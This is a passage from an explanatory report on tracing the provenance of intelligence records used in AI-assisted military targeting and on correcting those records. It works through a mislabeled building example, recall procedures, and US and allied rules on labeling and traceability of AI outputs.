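The dates alone would make some difference. If 1% of such buildings change use each year, the chance of a change between the 2013 image and 2026 is about 12%, not the 5% an analyst would calculate from the review date.

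The 2019 note makes a much bigger difference. At the same rate, the chance that the building had changed use by 2019 was 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8%. Suppose that analysts are 20 times as likely to write such a note about a converted building as about one that is still naval. The odds of a change rise from about 0.062 to

0.062 × 20 ≈ 1.24,

which is a probability of about 55%. The factor of 20 is invented, but even a factor of five would raise the chance to about 24%, far too high for anyone to strike the building without another look.

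Software can show the note only if it can search the tool where the note is stored and match the note to the entry for the same building. Matching by coordinates would be safer than matching by name, because the analyst may have used a different name for the place. The match could still fail in a walled compound where several buildings stand close together.

The last two rows of the output help prevent a different mistake. If the program were not connected to the imagery notes, it would find no contradiction, and a planner might read this as confirmation. A list of the systems it did not search shows the planner where contradictory evidence could still exist.

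The most important information has to be in the first line. A screen full of dates might only make the planner more confident, as long explanations did for readers of model answers. A clickable table of probability terms did little for readers, so putting the as-of date behind a link is unlikely to work either.

If nobody had taken or examined an image in 2019, the output would accurately show one origin from 2013 and no contradiction, but the building would still be a school. Provenance can show that nobody has looked at the building for 13 years, but someone has to order the new image. An age limit that blocks the record would at least keep planners from using it in the meantime.

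### Secret sources

Provenance can expose the identities of sources, which intelligence agencies most want to protect. If an output identified the source as a clerk at the port, a leak could get the clerk killed. The agency could instead give each source an arbitrary number and let software compare the numbers. The planner would see "three reports, one origin" without learning who the source was. Before the Iraq war, CIA reports from human sources often didn't show whether several reports came from the same person.

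The method works less well between countries. Allies would have to use the same number for the same source, and a service might refuse because the numbers would show its partners how many reports each source had produced. If it did, the output could give only a range, such as "between one and three origins".

Classification rules can also restrict who sees an answer. Under ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive on AI for American intelligence agencies, if a system could reveal or recreate classified data it has received, its output by default takes the highest classification of all that data. Staff may apply a lower classification where existing guidance supports it. If the 2019 note were top secret and the planner had only a secret clearance, adding the note could prevent the planner from seeing any of the answer.

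It would be better for the system to answer at the planner's level and add one line: "More highly classified information conflicts with this label. Contact the imagery office before use." The line reveals very little about the source. If even that is too sensitive, the system could block the record without giving a reason. This would irritate some planners, and they would need someone with access to explain or lift the block quickly.

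### Correcting every copy

In April 2026 a new image confirms that the building is a school. Correcting the entry is not enough, because target folders, briefings and summaries may still contain the old label. A program can find these products by following forward the same links that trace them back to an image. It starts with the entry, finds everything that came from it, then everything that came from those products, and notifies each owner.

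American intelligence agencies already have rules for correcting and withdrawing their products. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* allows only five kinds of notice and bans older titles such as "burn notice" and "fabrication notice". A "substantive revision" corrects part of a product that remains valid. A "substantive recall" withdraws a product because of serious doubts about its accuracy, source or analysis.

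An agency that withdraws a product must notify everyone who received it, explain the reason and tell them what to do. Every agency must also be able to find its own products that repeat or build on the withdrawn one, and must promptly tell their recipients. A central database is supposed to let any user check whether a product is still valid.

ODNI's *Revision Recall* adds a machine-readable format for the notices, with fields for the title, the type of notice, the date, the reason and the required action. Software could therefore act on a recall without waiting for someone to read an email. For example, it could put a warning on the planner's summary within seconds, or take the building off a draft target list until a person had looked at it.

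Such a system might have stopped analysts from reusing the report of the Iraqi defector whom the DIA had called a fabricator in 2002. It might not cover the naval facility, because ODNI wrote the rules for products that agencies send out. A database entry or an answer on one analyst's screen may not count as a product. The rules also call for electronic links between a notice and the original only "whenever possible".

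Missing links soon add up. Suppose that the entry fed three products, each of those fed three more, and each of those fed another three, for a total of 39. If people or programs recorded nine links in ten, the notices would reach

3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.9² + 27 × 0.9³ ≈ 30

of them. Seven of the nine products that still carried the old label would be in the last round. Those are the furthest from the analysts, and they probably include the briefings that commanders read.

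AI systems add places where an old label can survive. One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent that behaved strangely after bad information got into its memory. It recovered only when someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. An agent that stored "naval facility" in its working notes could repeat the label after staff corrected the database. The correction notice would have to reach those notes too, so the agent must record where each one came from.

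Training is harder to undo. If an agency had trained a model on old target records, a notice could not remove one label from the model's weights. The engineers Gopinath and colleagues interviewed wanted to trace "decision to model to data", but often had to find the cause of an error by experiment. Facts about particular buildings are safer in a database, where staff can correct them and the model can look them up each time.

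A federal statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires intelligence agencies to have guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when a model is retrained or retired. Such tracking would help an agency find programs that depend on a faulty model, but not the briefings that repeated its answers.

Corrections can also be wrong. A mistaken note that a barracks is a school could spread as fast as a correct one, and an enemy might plant a false one. Because a bitemporal database keeps the earlier rows, staff can reverse a correction and see who acted on it. Mistakenly striking a school is worse than sparing a barracks, so software can reasonably suspend a target on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before restoring it.

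### What official rules require of AI outputs

ICD 505, which ODNI signed in January 2025, contains the main American rules. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources prevents it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". People remain responsible for the analysis and must be able to challenge or reject the system's recommendations.

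ODNI also requires that AI systems, where relevant, let analysts follow the existing standards on uncertainty and sourcing, including Directive 206. In principle, an analyst who uses a model's summary in a finished report still has to describe the sources and the age of the information.

The directive does not require an output to show an as-of date or a count of origins. The word "practicable" also leaves each agency considerable discretion, since a busy office could decide that tracing every sentence takes too much work. The directive governs intelligence agencies, and Central Command's operations staff do not belong to one, so it would not automatically cover everything they do with Maven.

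More detailed rules apply to public and commercial information. In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard that covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and services, Federal News Network reported. Pangea Research, which explains such standards to open-source analysts, says analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. For an image-recognition model, that could include its accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose.

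If a company resells data, the citation should also identify who created or owns the original, where it is stored and any changes made to it. This would help a reader notice when two commercial maps share one source. When an important source is likely to change, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year after publishing the product. A year is short for targeting, where the entry for a building may stay in use for more than a decade after the website that described it is gone.

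It is uncertain how fully agencies apply the directive, which assigns much of the work to a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies. That work includes a common risk framework and the choice of a central register of models. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone held the position, which a House bill would write into law.

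A Senate bill would go further by requiring labels on AI outputs used to develop or inform lethal targeting, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes the aim as making the use of AI visible to all users, including military personnel, and prompting extra validation where appropriate.

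A "produced with AI" label on the summary would have done little to prevent the error with the naval facility. A person chose the wrong category, and the label would not have shown that the category dated from 2013. A planner who saw the label might read the summary more carefully but still trust the underlying entry. If nearly every output in a system like Maven eventually carries the label, planners will probably stop noticing it.

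Another part of the Senate bill, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, addresses the problem more directly. It would require the director of national intelligence to report on whether and how users learn about the limits of their AI tools, including when a tool's training data ends and which databases it can and cannot search. With those facts, a planner could tell whether a system could have found the 2019 note. But the bill would require only a report on current practice and would not make agencies show users this information.

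The same bill would have the chief AI officer examine whether agencies should mark information that AI has generated or materially modified, and how to preserve that marking as the information is passed on. ICD 505 makes the chief data officer for the intelligence agencies responsible for setting standards for documenting training data. The bill would abolish that officer's office, so someone else would have to take over the work.

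None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Congress was still considering the annual intelligence authorization act as a division of the larger defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

In 2021, NATO named traceability as one of its principles for the responsible use of AI, but the principle does not specify what an individual output must show. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so its labeling rules do not apply to a purely military targeting system.
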